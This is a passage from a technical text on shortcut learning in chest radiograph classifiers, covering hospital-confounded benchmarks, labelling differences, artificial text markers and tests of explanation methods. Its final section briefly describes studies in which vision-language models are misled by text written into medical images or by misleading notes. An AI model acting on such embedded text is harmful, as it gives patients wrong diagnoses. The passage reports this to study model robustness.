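Both versions of NuRD need extra knowledge, either of the nuisance itself or of an alteration that destroys the signs of disease. The theorem by Puli, Joshi and colleagues mentioned earlier shows that such knowledge is necessary in general. Without it, any algorithm can end up no better than chance even when a 90% accurate rule exists.

The proof uses the two yes-or-no features introduced earlier, a sign of disease and a hospital, and runs as follows.

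1. Define two families. In the first, the sign of disease is in position 1 and the hospital in position 2. In the second, they swap places. The sign of disease matches the label 90% of the time in both, while the hospital matches it with a probability ρ that varies within each family.
2. Set ρ = 0.9. Both features now match the label equally often, and they are independent of each other once the label is given. The two families therefore produce exactly the same training data.
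3. Look for a rule that beats chance everywhere in the first family. Of the 16 possible rules, only "follow position 1" does so at both ρ = 0 and ρ = 1.
4. Apply that rule to the second family, where position 1 holds the hospital. At ρ = 0 the hospital always points to the wrong diagnosis, so the rule is never right.

No rule can therefore beat chance throughout both families. The training data are identical in both, so an algorithm cannot use them to distinguish the families, and any rule it returns must fail in at least one.

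The theorem concerns the worst case, so standard training can still succeed on radiographs, as the cardiomegaly results show. That network was at least 61% accurate on conflicting images, and presumably more accurate on aligned ones, so it beats chance at every correlation strength, although its training did not specify which features to ignore. Every learning algorithm favours some features over others, such as certain shapes or textures, and pretraining adds further biases. These biases sometimes favour features of the disease, but they did not in the pneumonia version, where accuracy on conflicting images was about 31%.

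### The reversed design after the X-rays

Two years after the pneumonia benchmark, the same group used a reversed test set to study a different cause of failure. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask why networks take shortcuts even when the correct feature predicts the label perfectly. The main experiments use bird photographs, celebrity portraits and online comments, not radiographs, but a small artificial task keeps the X-ray benchmark's correlation strengths of 0.9 in training and 0.1 in testing.

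Each example in this task has 300 numbers. The first always equals the label, coded as 1 or −1. The second is the shortcut, which matches the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large. The rest are random noise. A linear model, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, could solve the task using only the first number. After standard training on 1,000 examples, it classified all of them correctly but scored below 40% on the reversed test set. It was right on about 90% of new aligned examples and 30% of new conflicting ones.

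The loss function explains why the model relies on the shortcut. Standard training keeps lowering the loss by increasing the margin, which is how far a score lies on the correct side of the threshold. A linear model trained this way tends towards the largest minimum margin for a given total size of the weights. Because the shortcut is a large number, a small weight on it produces a big margin for nine tenths of the examples. The model then fits the conflicting examples by memorising their noise, which doesn't help on new data. Puli and colleagues prove that this can happen even when there are more examples than weights. Penalising overly large margins removes the shortcut's advantage and pushes the model towards the correct feature.

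The accuracies on aligned and conflicting examples, about 90% and 30%, are close to the 96% and 31% calculated for pneumonia, but the cause may be quite different. In the artificial task, the shortcut adds no information, so a model that ignores it loses nothing on the training distribution. Pneumonia cannot be identified perfectly from a radiograph, especially at 32 by 32 pixels, so a model that ignored the hospital would predict the training labels less well. Either situation could produce a low score on a reversed test set. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how well the signs of disease alone can predict the label, which the missing reference model would have estimated.

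More recent work has kept the reversed test set but changed the nuisance variable. Müller and Berens, for example, used the patient's sex and took all their radiographs from CheXpert. Because these images come from one hospital, the result cannot be affected by differences in scanners and labelling between Stanford and Boston, which vary with the hospital in the mixed benchmark.

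## What differs between hospitals besides the images

Hospitals differ in more than their scanners and labelling. One hospital's patients may be older or sicker, more of them may be X-rayed in bed, and its radiologists may report pneumonia on less evidence. The nuisance-varying family represents all these differences with one binary variable, z.

Drawing at random from a fixed pool keeps the mix of images in each cell the same at every correlation strength. If pneumonia patients at hospital A are ten years older than those at B, that gap is the same at ρ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1. But raising ρ correlates the diagnosis with every difference between the hospitals, including age. A low score on the reversed test set may then show that the model relied on some difference between the hospitals, but not whether that difference was in the scanners or the patients. If the hospitals also label images differently,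 even that conclusion can be wrong.

### How far apart two hospitals can be

The collections that Zech and colleagues used differ in nearly every respect they recorded. The table gives their figures, except for the fifth row, which is calculated from the counts.

| | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age in years | 63.2 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Pneumonia | 34.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Consolidation | 59.7% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
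| Nodule | 1.3% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| Pneumonia labels per 100 consolidation labels | 57 | 29 | 150 |
| Who or what labelled the reports | a program trained on 405 hand-labelled reports | a program with handwritten grammar rules | human curators |

Age alone would be a useful clue. The standard deviation is about 16.5 years at both Mount Sinai and the NIH. If ages follow a bell curve, a random patient from Mount Sinai is older than a random patient from the NIH 76% of the time. If a benchmark paired pneumonia with Mount Sinai at ρ = 0.9, ranking patients by age would reach an AUC of about 0.71 for pneumonia, even if age did not predict pneumonia within either hospital. Networks can predict age from a radiograph. Jabbour and colleagues trained one to tell whether CheXpert patients were at least 63 years old, and it reached an AUC of 0.95.

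Hospitals also differ in where they X-ray patients. Of the Mount Sinai images whose records state how they were taken, 80% are portable scans, mostly from inpatient wards. Pairing pneumonia with Mount Sinai therefore also pairs it with patients too ill to walk to the X-ray room, and with the tubes and monitor leads they often have.

The fifth row of the table concerns the threshold for naming a disease. Pneumonia is a common cause of consolidation, yet the ratio of pneumonia labels to consolidation labels is twice as high at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, and higher still in Indiana. Mount Sinai's radiologists, or the program that read their reports, may have used the word "pneumonia" more freely than those at the NIH, or consolidation may more often have had a different cause at the NIH. The counts are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Zech and colleagues say their main limitation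 is that they could not fully assess which other factors contributed to the differences between hospitals.

### A gap without a shortcut

Different thresholds can make a model look as if it used the hospital when it does not. Take an invented example in which hospital A labels pneumonia liberally and hospital B strictly. At A, only 70% of the images labelled pneumonia show the disease, but all those labelled healthy are healthy. At B, every image labelled pneumonia shows it, but 10% of those labelled healthy do too. Now test a perfect detector that finds every case of pneumonia and ignores the hospital. Against the labels, it scores as follows:

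| | Pneumonia paired with A | Pneumonia paired with B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned images | (70% + 90%) / 2 = 80% | (100% + 100%) / 2 = 100% |
| Conflicting images | (100% + 100%) / 2 = 100% | (70% + 90%) / 2 = 80% |
| Test set at ρ' = 0.9 | 82% | 98% |
| Reversed test set, ρ' = 0.1 | 98% | 82% |

When pneumonia is paired with hospital B, accuracy drops by 16 points on the reversed test set, which looks like the effect of a moderate shortcut. Accuracy rises by 16 points if the pairing is swapped, which could hide a real shortcut.

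One safeguard is to build the benchmark with both pairings. A shortcut lowers accuracy on conflicting images under either pairing, while the effect of the labels changes sign when the pairing is reversed. If the shortcut is about equally strong under both pairings, averaging the two accuracy gaps between aligned and conflicting images cancels the effect of the labels. Averaging also works when one hospital's patients are harder to diagnose. The five cohorts from Mount Sinai and the NIH include both pairings, as do the eleven mixes of ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. The pneumonia benchmark built from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR has only one.

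Different thresholds also make the hospital useful for predicting the label when ρ = 0.5. Hospital A would probably label a faint shadow as pneumonia and hospital B would probably label it as healthy, so a network that can identify the hospital can predict the label better than one that cannot. Balancing the four cells equalises how often each label occurs, but the thresholds still differ, so the hospital remains useful for prediction.

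### One labelling program, two kinds of report

The same program can label both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which should make them safer to mix than most pairs of datasets. The labels may still differ in meaning, because the program extracts them from reports that different radiologists wrote about different patients.

Jabbour and colleagues counted uncertain mentions as positive and left out cases without a label in both datasets. In their resampled training sets for pneumonia, 84% to 90% of cases were positive in CheXpert (Stanford), but only 45% to 57% were in MIMIC-CXR (Boston). Resampling may have shifted these shares somewhat, but the difference is large. It suggests that when Stanford radiologists mention pneumonia in a report, they usually raise it as a possibility, while Boston radiologists rule it out about as often as they raise it.

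The definition of "healthy" therefore strongly affects which patients a benchmark compares. If it means that the report denies pneumonia, Stanford has few such images, and they show patients in whom someone considered the diagnosis. If it includes every patient whose report never mentions pneumonia, most of the group will be people in whom nobody suspected it. A benchmark builder can apply the same written rule at both hospitals and still compare different kinds of patients.

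The correlation between age and diagnosis also differs between hospitals. Jabbour and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.18 between age and the label for edema (fluid in the lungs) in MIMIC-CXR, against 0.08 in CheXpert. For pneumonia, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.04. These correlations are weak, but a model trained mostly on sick patients from MIMIC-CXR and healthy ones from CheXpert would learn them along with the other differences between the hospitals.

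### Mixing adults with small children

The problem is much worse when a benchmark builder chooses two hospitals whose patient populations barely overlap. In *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, Bellot and van der Schaar (2022) tried to replicate the Mount Sinai experiment with public data by combining images from the NIH with images from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in China.

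One benchmark has two training sets of 2,002 images each, so that a method can compare them and learn which features have an unstable link to the label. The NIH supplied 90% of the pneumonia patients in one training set and 80% in the other, and Guangzhou supplied the rest. In the test set of 1,144 images, the NIH supplied only 10% of the pneumonia patients. Half of each set had pneumonia.

Standard training reached 91.6% accuracy on the training data and 52.7% on the test set. The researchers compared it with several alternatives, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for finding features that predict the label equally well in every training set. Their own method, DIRM, penalises differences between the training sets in how the loss changes with the model's parameters.

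| | Training | Reversed test | Aligned (a) | Conflicting (b) | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 91.6% | 52.7% | 99% | 48% | 73% |
| IRM | 89.3% | 58.6% | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| DIRM | 84.4% | 63.1% | 89% | 60% | 74% |

The last three columns come from the straight-line formula, with an average training strength of 0.85. The calculation assumes that the patients without pneumonia came from the two hospitals in the opposite proportions, which the paper does not state explicitly. It also assumes that the networks would score as well on new images of the same kind as they did in training. If they partly memorised their training images, the true accuracy on aligned images is lower.

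On these assumptions, DIRM's ten-point gain on the reversed test set barely improved balanced accuracy. As with NuRD on the pneumonia benchmark, the method mostly traded accuracy on aligned images for accuracy on conflicting ones. The size of the gain also depended on when in training DIRM's penalty increased, which is hard to choose in advance. When Bellot and van der Schaar varied this point, test accuracy ranged from 54.1% to 63.8%.

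Patient age is a bigger difficulty. The Guangzhou images show small children, while the average NIH patient is 47 years old. The paper does not discuss age. It attributes the correlation to how each hospital collects its data, and points to a visible difference along the top edge of the average pneumonia image. But a network could separate these collections by the size and shape of the chest, even if both hospitals had used the same scanner with the same settings.

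It is also unclear whether the network took a shortcut at all. Only about 300 of the 2,002 pneumonia images in training showed children, compared with about 515 of the 572 in the test set. Pneumonia may look different in a child's smaller chest than in an adult's, and 300 examples may have been too few for a network with two convolutional layers. The 48% accuracy on conflicting images could come from guessing, or from a network that detects pneumonia moderately well but relies on the hospital when in doubt.

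Training a network only on children, using the 300 or so with pneumonia and an equal number without, would help to decide between these explanations. If it diagnoses sick children better than the network trained on the full mixture, then including adults made the second network worse at diagnosing children, and a shortcut is likely. If both do badly, the shortage of examples is enough to explain the result.

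Even if a model were confirmed to use a shortcut, it would be hard to judge whether that was a fault. A model can ignore the scanner without losing medically useful information, but doctors read a child's radiograph differently from an adult's, and a good model might have to do the same. A method that removed every trace of the hospital from this mixture would also remove information about the patient's age.

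### Checks before blaming the scanner

Anyone who builds a benchmark from two hospitals can measure how much of the gap comes from something other than a shortcut between them.

The easiest check is to train a model at one hospital and test it at the other. A model trained at only one hospital cannot have learned to associate the other with a diagnosis. When Zech and colleagues did this, the NIH model's AUC fell from 0.750 at the NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model's AUC fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at the NIH. The cause must be some mixture of different patients, images and labels, along with shortcuts within each hospital that did not work at the other. The size of the drop also depends on how much training data each model had. The Mount Sinai model trained on roughly 10,000 pneumonia images and the NIH model on about 950.

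The predicted probabilities transferred far worse than the ranking. A calibration slope of 1 means the observed frequency of disease rises in step with the predicted probability. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH patients and 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai patients. These models would do badly at a fixed threshold in the other hospital even if their ranking were perfect, so if a benchmark reports only accuracy, readers can mistake a difference in prevalence for a shortcut.

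*Matching* goes further and removes some of the differences. The builder selects patients so that each cell has the same age distribution and the same share of bedside images. With the means and standard deviations given above, the age distributions of Mount Sinai and the NIH overlap by only about 62%, so two equally large collections would lose more than a third of their images to age matching alone. Age matching between Guangzhou and the NIH would leave almost no images.

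Matching patients on the wrong attributes can also be falsely reassuring. Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) unintentionally show this in *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on radiographs from two hospitals in Lombardy. At one hospital, they compared 115 patients who had COVID-19 with 115 patients from the year before, matched by age and sex. Both groups had a mean age of 70, but staff had taken 87 of the COVID-19 images at the bedside, compared with only 16 of the others. A program using only whether an image was taken at the bedside would have been right for 186 of the 230 patients, or 81%. The researchers also did not match for severity, and none of the earlier patients' reports described lung abnormalities.

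The test set contained only bedside images from the other hospital, so the view could not help the classifier. The AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.89 in cross-validation on the training hospitals. This drop is consistent with the classifier having used the view as a clue, although the test set was small and the sensitivity and specificity barely changed.

The only direct way to check for differences in labelling is to have radiologists relabel a sample. They should see images from all four cells in random order, without the original label or the name of the hospital. A hundred images per cell would be enough to find large differences. If 80% of the pneumonia labels were correct at one hospital and 60% at the other, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 8 to 32 points. Rafferty and Rajan checked 120 images per dataset across several labels, which is too few to compare a single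 diagnosis this way. The relabelled images can also serve as a test set in which "pneumonia" means the same thing at both hospitals.

Finally, the builder can train a reference model on equal numbers of images from each cell, with the same total as in the correlated training set. If the reference model is also less accurate on conflicting images, the correlation did not cause that gap, and subtracting it from the correlated model's gap gives a better estimate of the harm the correlation did. The reference model may still use hospital identity if labels mean different things at different hospitals, so this check works best together with relabelling.

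### Varying one recorded attribute

The other way to avoid differences between hospitals is to take all the images from one dataset and vary a recorded patient attribute instead of the hospital. The table compares three such experiments on CheXpert. The last row gives the results after the researchers removed the correlation from the training data, either by choosing different patients or by repeating images from the cells with few images.

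| | Jabbour and colleagues | Fay et al. | Müller and Berens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | pneumonia | pleural effusion | pleural effusion |
| Attribute | sex | sex and age | sex |
| Training strength ρ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Training images | 6,412 | 4,126 | a subsample of 100,014 |
| Measure | AUC | accuracy | AUC |
| Balanced test set | 0.63 | 64.0% | 0.79 |
| Reversed test set | not used | 42.6% | 0.46 |
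| Balanced test set, correlation removed | 0.82 | 76.4% | 0.88 |

Jabbour and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other collections. In MIMIC-CXR, correlating pneumonia with sex in the training set lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.53. The other collection was a cohort of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital. At least two clinicians had diagnosed each patient from the chart and the X-ray, which avoids most of the problems with labels taken from reports. Correlating heart failure with sex in this cohort's training set lowered the AUC from 0.81 to 0.66, although the test set had only 111 patients. A shortage of training data cannot explain these drops, because the correlated training sets were slightly larger than the uncorrelated ones.

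They also scored a model's predictions against the attribute as if it were the diagnosis. In one comparison, a network trained to find heart failure had an AUC of 0.59 for heart failure and 0.92 for sex. The same test would work for hospitals if the test set is balanced.

Fay et al. come closest to imitating a bundle of differences, because they tied effusion to both sex and age. Most of the patients with effusion were of one sex and one age group, either under 50 or over 60. Standard training scored 42.6% on the reversed test set, compared with 57.4% in a separate experiment that tied effusion to sex alone. This suggests that a second clue makes a model more likely to rely on a shortcut, but the training set for sex alone was more than twice as large, which may also explain some of the gap.

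Their results also test the straight-line formula. With sex alone, standard training scored 85.4% on data like the training set. If the strength was 0.9 here too, this score and the 57.4% imply an accuracy of 89% on aligned images and 54% on conflicting ones, and therefore 71.4% on a balanced set. The measured value was 71.5%. For sex and age together, the formula predicts 62.6%, and the measured value was 64.0%. The formula seems to hold well when all the images come from one dataset.

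The size of the training data is another advantage. CheXpert records patients' sex and includes many patients of each sex, so Müller and Berens could sample their correlated training set from 100,014 frontal images of 39,979 patients. This also made it practical to repeat the training at several correlation strengths.

Comparison between the two effusion studies and the hospital experiments is limited because the baseline networks in the effusion studies were trained to predict the patient's sex as well as the diagnosis, from separate parts of a shared representation. The networks in the hospital experiments were trained without information about where each image came from. Training a network to recognise sex makes it more likely that the network can easily use sex as a clue to the diagnosis, so performance might drop less with an ordinary classifier.

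In Müller and Berens's baseline network, a simple classifier could recover sex with 85% accuracy from the part of the representation meant for effusion, but could recover effusion with only 68% accuracy. After rebalancing, the AUC on the reversed test set rose from 0.46 to 0.84, yet sex could still be recovered with 67% accuracy. The rebalanced network evidently still encoded sex but relied on it much less.

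### What a single hospital leaves out

A patient's sex is visible in particular parts of the body. When Jabbour and colleagues mapped which regions a network used to recognise it, breast tissue and the shoulder blades stood out. The hospital signal, however, is present in the texture and contrast of nearly the whole image. A method that suppresses a localised signal may fail on one spread across the image, so success with sex in CheXpert is weak evidence that a method will work across hospitals.

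A design that uses only one dataset also doesn't test what happens when the labels change their meaning or the patients come from a different population. Leaving out these changes makes the results easier to interpret, but they are a large part of why models fail at a new hospital. Some of the correlations that such a design treats as spurious are also partly real. Jabbour and colleagues point out that older adults are at greater risk of pneumonia in general, so a model that uses age may be using a correlation that holds at other hospitals too.

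A recorded attribute can also reflect several differences between patients at once. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR predicted whether a patient had Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70, but age alone predicted it equally well. An experiment that correlates pneumonia with insurance therefore partly tests the effect of age. Resampling to change the strength of the correlation also changes which patients are in the training set, so Jabbour and colleagues consider comparisons between different strengths invalid in such designs.

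To avoid this, they blurred the images of one group slightly more than those of the other, which changes the correlation without changing the patients. When a network could easily tell the two degrees of blur apart, a perfect correlation between blur and heart failure lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.53. Adding artificial text markers to the images also keeps everything else fixed.

One compromise between the two approaches is to use a technical property that already varies within one hospital. In SpurBreast, a breast MRI dataset, Won et al. tied the tumour label to the scanner's magnetic field strength. Accuracy was 99% in validation but 52% to 55% on a test set without the correlation. Something similar could be done with radiographs where a hospital uses scanners from several makers. At Mount Sinai, however, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different makers, so varying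 the scanner would also have changed the mix of patients.

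## Adding artificial text markers

Jabbour and colleagues blurred one group's radiographs slightly more than the other's, which linked an image feature to the diagnosis without changing which patients were in the training set. Adding artificial text does the same, and it more closely resembles the marks hospitals leave on their images. The researcher writes a string, such as a hospital's initials, onto a chosen share of the radiographs and leaves the rest unchanged.

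### Blending text into the pixels

The researcher first chooses the text, its size, its position and its opacity. Software then draws the text as a mask m with the same dimensions as the radiograph. The mask is 1 where there is ink, 0 where there is none, and something in between at the edges of the letters. The new brightness of each pixel u is

x′(u) = [1 − α m(u)] x(u) + α m(u) c

where x(u) is the original brightness, c is the brightness of the text and α is the opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid).

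The marker's visibility depends on the brightness of the image under it. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), white text at half opacity raises a dark corner pixel from 20 to about 138, but it raises a pixel of bright bone only from 230 to about 243.

In the last step, the researcher sets the correlation by adding the marker to each positive image with probability q1 and to each negative image with probability q0. The table shows the expected counts for 10,000 images with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1, first with equally common classes and then with a rarer disease.

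| Prevalence | Pneumonia, marked | Pneumonia, unmarked | Healthy, marked | Healthy, unmarked | Pneumonia among marked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 4,500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 900 | 8,100 | 50% |

The first row has the same structure as a hospital benchmark with ρ = 0.9. In the second row, a marked image is as likely to come from a healthy patient as from a sick one, but the marker is just as useful for ranking patients because its AUC when used alone is (1 + q1 − q0) / 2 = 0.90 in both rows.

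Adding markers keeps every image in the dataset at any correlation strength, whereas resampling discards images from the larger hospital-diagnosis groups to keep them in proportion to the smallest. The marker is also independent of age, severity and scanner within each class, because it is assigned at random.

This independence lets us calculate how much a network *should* rely on the marker, given its training data. A marker multiplies the odds of pneumonia by q1/q0 = 9, and its absence multiplies them by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0) = 1/9. Adding the marker to an unmarked image should therefore multiply the odds by 81, which raises their logarithm by about 4.4. A hospital benchmark has no such reference value for a single image, because nobody can change a patient's hospital and keep everything else the same.

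### The same patient with and without the marker

The main advantage of an artificial marker is that every test image exists in two versions, x without the marker and x′ with it. The patient, the disease and the label are identical in both, so any difference in the model's output comes from the marker. Two summaries are useful. The average score change is

Δ = (1/n) × Σ [f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)]

and the share of flipped diagnoses is the number of patients whose diagnosis differs between the two versions, divided by n. In this invented example, a score of 0.5 or more counts as pneumonia:

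| Patient | Score without marker | Score with marker | Change | Diagnosis flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 | no |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.56 | +0.26 | yes |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | +0.26 | yes |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.79 | +0.24 | no |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.92 | +0.12 | no |

The average change is 0.21, and two of the five diagnoses flip, or 40%.

The marker triples the predicted odds of pneumonia for all five patients, but scores near 0 and 1 change less. Log-odds are therefore a better scale for comparing patients, and here they rise by ln 3 ≈ 1.1 for every patient. If the network had been trained on the data in the earlier table, this increase would be far below the 4.4 that the data justified. The comparison assumes that the scores behave like real probabilities. An overconfident network exaggerates every change in log-odds, including those caused by the marker.

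The number of flips depends on the threshold and on which patients are in the test set. Patients 4 and 5 cannot flip to pneumonia because the model already gives them that diagnosis. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) excludes such cases with a "spurious score", the percentage of images that flip among those the model does not already assign to the marker's class. Two of the first three patients flip, so the score here is 67%.

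If every test image got the marker, the AUC would not reflect this effect, just as it does not when all the images come from a single new hospital. An experiment that reports AUCs therefore has to mark images of sick and healthy patients differently.

A control is still necessary because any bright patch might change a network's output, even if the network has never seen the marker. The researcher should run the same pairs through a model trained on clean images, or add text that was uncorrelated with the label in training.

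### Watermarks on MIMIC-CXR

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, used markers to compare two ways of training the same kind of network. The first trained a convolutional network on labels for five conditions: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. The second, CLIP, used pairs of images and texts instead of labels. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder to turn each input into a list of numbers, so that a radiograph and its own report get similar lists while mismatched pairs get different ones. Palepu and Beam expected CLIP to ignore visual features that had no counterpart in the reports.

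They gave each condition its own symbol. During training, they selected each MIMIC-CXR image for marking with probability 0.9. A selected image got the symbols of all its positive labels with probability 0.9, and otherwise the symbols of all its negative labels. An image therefore carried a given condition's symbol with probability q1 = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the patient had the condition and q0 = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the patient did not.

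The link was stronger than it appears from these numbers, because the number of symbols on an image also helps indicate whether they are correct. A patient with one condition has one symbol if the marking is correct and four if it is wrong. A lone symbol could be wrong only if the patient had four of the five conditions, which is presumably uncommon. A lone symbol in training was therefore almost always correct, and the test images never had more than one.

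For testing, Palepu and Beam used 234 CheXpert images that three radiologists had labelled by consensus. For each condition, they made one version of this test set with the symbol on every positive image and another with the symbol on every negative image. The table gives AUCs averaged over the five conditions. Before fine-tuning, CLIP has no output for a diagnosis, so its score for a condition was the similarity between an image and the average of 50 reports positive only for that condition.

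| Model | Original images | Symbol on the sick | Symbol on the healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, trained on clean images | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Supervised, trained on marked images | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| the same, fine-tuned on clean images | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP, trained on clean images | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| CLIP, trained on marked images | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
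| the same, fine-tuned on clean images | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The first row is the control, a network that had not trained on the symbols and was unaffected by them. The second row is more surprising. The network trained on marked images did as well as the control on the original radiographs, so it had learned to recognise disease, and a test on clean images would not have revealed that it also relied on the symbols. When the symbols were on the healthy patients' images, it almost always ranked those patients as more likely to be ill than the patients with disease.

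Fine-tuning on 1% of CheXpert's training images, roughly 2,200 radiographs without symbols, hardly affected the supervised network's response to the symbols. This makes sense, because the loss can only penalise a response to a symbol if some training image contains one. A network can therefore learn more about disease from images without symbols and still respond to the symbols.

CLIP changed much more, from 0.165 to 0.648, and Palepu and Beam conclude that such models "forget" shortcuts faster. However, the comparison was biased in CLIP's favour. Its image encoder had no classification layer, so the researchers added one and trained it only on clean images. The supervised network kept the layer that had learned to predict diagnoses from the symbols. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that retraining only the last layer can greatly reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut, so the new layer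 may explain much of CLIP's larger change. Replacing the supervised network's last layer as well would have made the comparison fair.

The results before fine-tuning give more modest support for CLIP, because an AUC of 0.165 is better than 0.001 but still far below chance. The idea that CLIP ignores features without a counterpart in the text also doesn't quite apply to these symbols. A symbol that stands for edema helps match a radiograph to a report that mentions edema, so CLIP's training encourages the model to use it.

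Among the models trained on clean images, fine-tuned CLIP was more robust but scored lower on the original images, averaging 0.812 against 0.867 for the supervised network. Most of the difference comes from atelectasis, where CLIP scored 0.642 and the supervised network 0.844. Palepu and Beam nevertheless describe the fine-tuned CLIP models as comparable to the supervised ones or slightly better.

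Other studies also find that CLIP models respond to text on X-rays. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of radiographs from COVID-19 patients as similar because both images had text-like annotations. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative images from the source that supplied the COVID-19 cases. In *Dyslexify* (2025), a CLIP model for X-rays encoded text more strongly than one for skin lesions, possibly because many radiographs carry an "R".

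### Testing explanation methods

Markers are also useful for testing tools that are supposed to reveal shortcuts, such as heatmaps. Nobody knows for certain what a network relies on in real radiographs, so nobody can say whether a heatmap is right. When a marker is added, its exact position is known, and comparing the paired images shows whether the network uses it.

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect cardiomegaly in CheXpert chest X-rays after adding a hospital tag to the lower left corner of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. They left the negative images unaltered. In separate experiments, they replaced the tag with bright vertical lines or with a slanting dark area that hid part of the lower image.

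With q0 = 0, only sick patients have tags, so a tag proves the disease at every strength above zero. Raising q1 only increases the number of sick patients who can be identified by a tag. The AUC of the tag alone is 0.60 when q1 is 20%, 0.75 at 50%, 0.90 at 80% and 1 at 100%. The test images contained tags in the same proportions, and the AUC of the trained networks also rose with q1, until it was almost perfect at 100%.

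Sun and colleagues then took up to 100 test images whose predicted diagnosis flipped when they added the marker. For each explanation method, they measured how many of the marker's pixels were among the 10% rated most important, and whether adding the marker changed the explanation. SHAP, which estimates how much each segment of an image contributes to the score, located the tags very well but the bright lines poorly, probably because a small tag fits inside one segment. Attri-Net, a classifier designed to produce its own explanations, gave the most balanced results across the three markers. Guided Backpropagation, which traces the score back to the pixels, rated the marker about equally important whether or not the training data had contained it.

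Some values at 100% are missing because no diagnosis flipped. This is hard to explain, because a network that relied on the tag alone should have changed its diagnosis for nearly every patient.

Adebayo and colleagues, who did not use chest X-rays, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their networks estimated the stage of bone development from hand radiographs and graded arthritis from knee radiographs. They also used photographs of dogs. They added the tag "MGH" to the hand radiographs of all children who had not reached puberty, and also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a marker if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every marker.

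They scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On the hand radiographs, networks that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the explanation method. Normal networks scored 0.46 to 0.61, although they should have scored close to zero. The maps highlighted the tag even when it had no effect on the diagnosis, presumably because it was conspicuous. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

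The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Sun and colleagues checked whether an explanation points to a marker whose position they knew, and only on images where the marker had changed the diagnosis. Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder task of noticing a shortcut that nobody had thought of. In their user study, 200 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how willing they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers. For a model with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation tested. Among participants warned about possible shortcuts, the median was still 4 without explanations, but 2 with a method that tests concepts named in advance and 3 with the other two types. Someone who already suspects a particular marker can add it to some images and count how many diagnoses change, which is simpler than reading a heatmap.

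These results also weaken the evidence from the prototype maps that highlighted burnt-in text in Gautam and colleagues' experiment. Researchers can use such maps to decide what to test, then test it with paired images.

### Attention to text without a change in diagnosis

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) removed real text instead. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses many small components, called attention heads, to set how much each patch contributes at each stage. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, one of the network's 144 heads concentrated on the top left corner, where hospitals often stamp text.

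Removing text is harder than adding it because the original pixels underneath are unknown. When the researchers covered the corner with flat grey, the head's attention to it increased, since a uniform square also stands out. They then used inpainting, which fills a region with texture from its surroundings, and attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the images where the head's attention had focused on the corner, and barely changed in the others.

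They then switched the head off in a transformer trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three such heads changed more diagnoses, but again no more often in the first group. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network spreads the shortcut over many components, so switching off a few does not remove it.

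A simpler explanation is that the diagnosis hardly depended on the text. The head was first found in a network that had trained on everyday photographs and had never learned to diagnose anything, so the head's attention to the corner cannot have come from a link between text and disease. It may respond to contrast instead. Comparing each patient's diagnosis before and after inpainting would help decide between the two explanations.

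### Models that can read

Vision-language models answer written questions about images. Text in an image can mislead them without any correlation in the training data, because they can respond to the text's meaning. According to *Coupled or Independent?* (2026), Clusmann and colleagues misled leading models with text written into six kinds of medical image, even when the text had low contrast. Having a second copy of the model check the answer did not solve the problem for three of the four models.

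Such an attack doesn't use the probabilities q1 and q0, but the paired comparison works as before. The wording of the marker matters more, because a disease name tests whether the model follows written claims, while arbitrary initials test whether it has learned an association. Written claims can strongly influence a model even when they are outside the image. In *MC-CXR* (2026), a misleading preliminary note supplied with a chest X-ray overturned an average of 78.1% of the decisions that ten models had got right from the image alone.

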